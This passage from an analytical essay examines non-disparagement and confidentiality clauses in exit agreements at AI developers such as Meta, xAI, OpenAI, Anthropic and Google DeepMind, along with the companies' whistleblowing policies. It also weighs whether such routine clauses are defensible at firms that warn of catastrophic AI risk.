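Meta's 2022 layoff agreement barred "critical" comments to anyone, and nothing suggests that AI staff had a less restrictive version. In 2026 Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and their reports would go to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. This may help current employees, but it doesn't help a former researcher who thinks those two people already know about the problem and have chosen to ignore it.

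### xAI and SpaceX

Less is on record about the terms at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, than at any other American developer. In *X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC vs. Xuechen Li* (2025), xAI accused a former employee of misappropriating trade secrets and breaching two documents, a confidentiality and inventions agreement and a "Termination Certificate". Departing technology workers often sign such a certificate to confirm that they have returned company property and will keep the company's secrets. Both documents appear to be ordinary protection for confidential information, and neither is evidence of a non-disparagement clause.

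Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) alleges that xAI fired Kim, an engineer, in September 2025 because he kept pressing for stronger safety measures. The complaint mentions no severance agreement. Kim probably did not sign one with a general release, because the release would have covered the claims he is now bringing.

Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. If true, this was a serious wrong, but it differs from what OpenAI did because Kim's equity had not yet vested.

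There is more evidence about SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought xAI in February 2026 and, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, took on its liabilities. In March 2024, the National Labor Relations Board's prosecutors accused SpaceX of making severance pay conditional on unlawful confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The agreements also allegedly required people to take disputes to arbitration and barred them from joining class actions (Fortune, 2024). Insurance Journal's *SpaceX Forced Workers to Sign Illegal Severance Agreements, Claims NLRB* (2024) says confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses are common in severance agreements, so the accusation, which is not a ruling, concerns a fairly ordinary agreement.

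xAI had already merged with X, formerly Twitter, whose 2022 layoff agreement had strict non-disparagement terms. With two such companies in the same group, it would be no surprise if xAI's severance agreement contained a similar clause, but no public document shows that it does.

### What the developers said in 2025 and 2026

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), AI developers reported whether their employment, separation and settlement agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing concerns about AI safety.

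OpenAI said it had no non-disparagement clauses in such agreements, except where someone had entered a mutual one. It acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, but said they made exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators. Google DeepMind also said its clauses limited only public disclosure, but did not specify whether they covered confidentiality, disparagement or both. Anthropic said it included no such restrictions. xAI answered other questions but left this one blank.

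Anthropic's answer sounds the best but is probably too broad. Almost every technology company requires its staff to keep confidential information secret, which could deter a former employee from publishing the results of an alarming safety test. OpenAI admits this in its answer. Anthropic may have thought the question was about clauses aimed at criticism, in which case its answer is consistent with what it said in 2024.

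The companies have also published more of their whistleblowing policies. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish its full policy, as OpenAI had. Anthropic's policy was still private late that year but was public by the time of the 2026 index. The Information reported that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic endorsed one such law, California's SB 53, in September 2025.

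The 2026 index scores companies from 0 to 10 on whether they explicitly state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The table lists each developer's score alongside what is known about its exit terms.

| Developer | Non-disparagement terms on record | Latest known position | Score for exceptions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In severance agreements by default until it began removing them in June 2024 | Says its agreements have no clauses that could deter safety disclosures (2025) | 9 |
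| OpenAI | In exit documents tied to vested equity until May 2024 | Says it has none except mutual ones (2025) | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Says its clauses limit only public disclosure (2025) | 9 (Google) |
| Meta | In its 2022 layoff agreement | Still enforcing a former executive's 2017 agreement (2026) | 0 |
| Microsoft | Unknown | US exception for workplace conduct perceived as illegal (2022) | Not assessed |
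| xAI | Unknown | Left the survey question blank (2025) | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so xAI's zero does not show that the company would use a contract against a whistleblower. Meta's zero is more informative because the institute separately reported that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" (the one with Sarah Wynn-Williams) had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy. The high scores also call for caution because they are based on companies' policies and survey answers, which the institute did not report checking against signed agreements.

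The same index ranks the companies differently on protection for people who responsibly go to the media after internal and official channels have failed, or when danger is imminent. Google received a perfect 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Anthropic's score is hard to reconcile with its statement in the 2025 survey that its policy, then still private, broadly protected external disclosures in such circumstances. Google's score is also hard to reconcile with its statement that its clauses limit public disclosure. Google's policy may override those clauses in an emergency, but a researcher would want written confirmation of that before deciding whether to call a reporter.

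During the 2024 controversy, people claimed that no other leading AI developer had a policy like OpenAI's. The claim has held up reasonably well for vested equity, since no public document shows another developer threatening to cancel earned equity unless a departing employee promised not to criticise it. However, much of the support for the claim is a lack of contrary evidence, which secrecy clauses make scarce. The claim was wrong about secret promises not to criticise the company, because Anthropic had used them since at least 2022 and Meta's layoff agreement was in some ways broader than OpenAI's.

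### The argument from normality

Defenders of the AI developers can argue that non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses are routine in severance agreements, that the developers' clauses were of this kind, and that routine practices need no special defence. The templates support the claim that such clauses are routine for people who receive severance. Most of Anthropic's terms are comparable to these routine clauses, but OpenAI's are not, because of the equity condition. The remaining question is whether a routine practice needs a special defence.

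That step is partly right, because a routine clause can get into a contract without anyone intending to silence critics. In the discussion of McCandlish's statement, a participant, kave, said the clauses would be somewhat less bad if a lawyer had put them in a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever objected. The person who published the startup letter likewise advised against reading much into Anthropic's old documents. This is a good reason to blame Anthropic less for having had the clause, but it doesn't justify keeping the clause once the company has noticed it.

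It also does not excuse the delay. Anthropic had recognised the problem by 1 June 2024 but said nothing publicly for another month, while people who had signed agreements like Nanda's had good reason to think they could not even mention that the agreements existed. Another participant thought Anthropic should have spoken when the news about OpenAI broke. Revising contracts takes lawyers time, but the company could have quickly told people by email that it would not enforce the old ones.

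A routine clause can also be unlawful. The wording of Anthropic's American agreements does not appear to be public, but if it was like the startup letter's, some of the agreements the company offered between the *McLaren Macomb* decision in February 2023 and June 2024 probably broke federal labour law.

The ordinary commercial reasons for these clauses apply to AI developers too. One-sided accounts may even harm these companies more than they harm most employers, because journalists follow their internal disputes so closely. A dismissed employee's opinion of a manager is no more likely to be accurate at a company that builds dangerous technology than at any other.

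Critics argue that restricting former employees' speech is more serious at AI developers because these companies themselves warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. A company that gives such a warning is asking the public to trust the judgement of a small number of insiders. If those who leave cannot speak freely, outsiders lose one of the few ways to check whether that trust is deserved. When a payments company silences a former employee, it mostly keeps information from customers and job applicants, who can go elsewhere, whereas people could not escape an AI catastrophe by switching to another developer's product.

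The critics' argument also applies to drug companies and carmakers, whose products can kill people too. Defenders can cite this to show that AI is not a special case, but it doesn't answer the argument. AI developers also have a weaker case for relying on official channels. Someone who knows that a medicine is dangerous can go to an agency that can take it off the market, while someone who thinks an AI company is moving recklessly may find that no law forbids it and no agency has the authority to intervene.

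A company could try to satisfy both sides by keeping the clause and exempting safety, which is roughly what Anthropic first promised its former staff. But safety concerns can be hard to separate from other criticism, as Nanda's views show. Once released, he had little to say against the company and said he would seriously consider returning. His main criticism was that it might be too willing to push AI capabilities forward and intensify the race between developers, which concerns both safety and Anthropic's business strategy. A former employee covered only by the exemption would have to guess whether the company's lawyers would treat such a criticism as exempt.

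Removing the clause altogether is simpler, and companies would probably lose little by doing so. Amy Spurling told Fortune (2023) that companies want severance agreements signed "so employees can't sue them", and the release of claims achieves that without a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI and Anthropic now say they do without these clauses in nearly all cases, which makes it harder for their competitors to argue that the clauses are necessary.

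Anthropic has itself rejected the argument that these clauses are acceptable because they are standard. McCandlish wrote that the company's routine use of them, "even in these narrow cases", conflicted with its mission, and that "standard corporate best practices won't cut it when the stakes are this high". He was writing under public pressure, so the concession may have been partly public relations. But his reasoning applies to any developer whose leaders describe similar stakes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support a pause in frontier AI development, yet in its most recent known answer, DeepMind said that its agreements still limit what people can disclose to the public.
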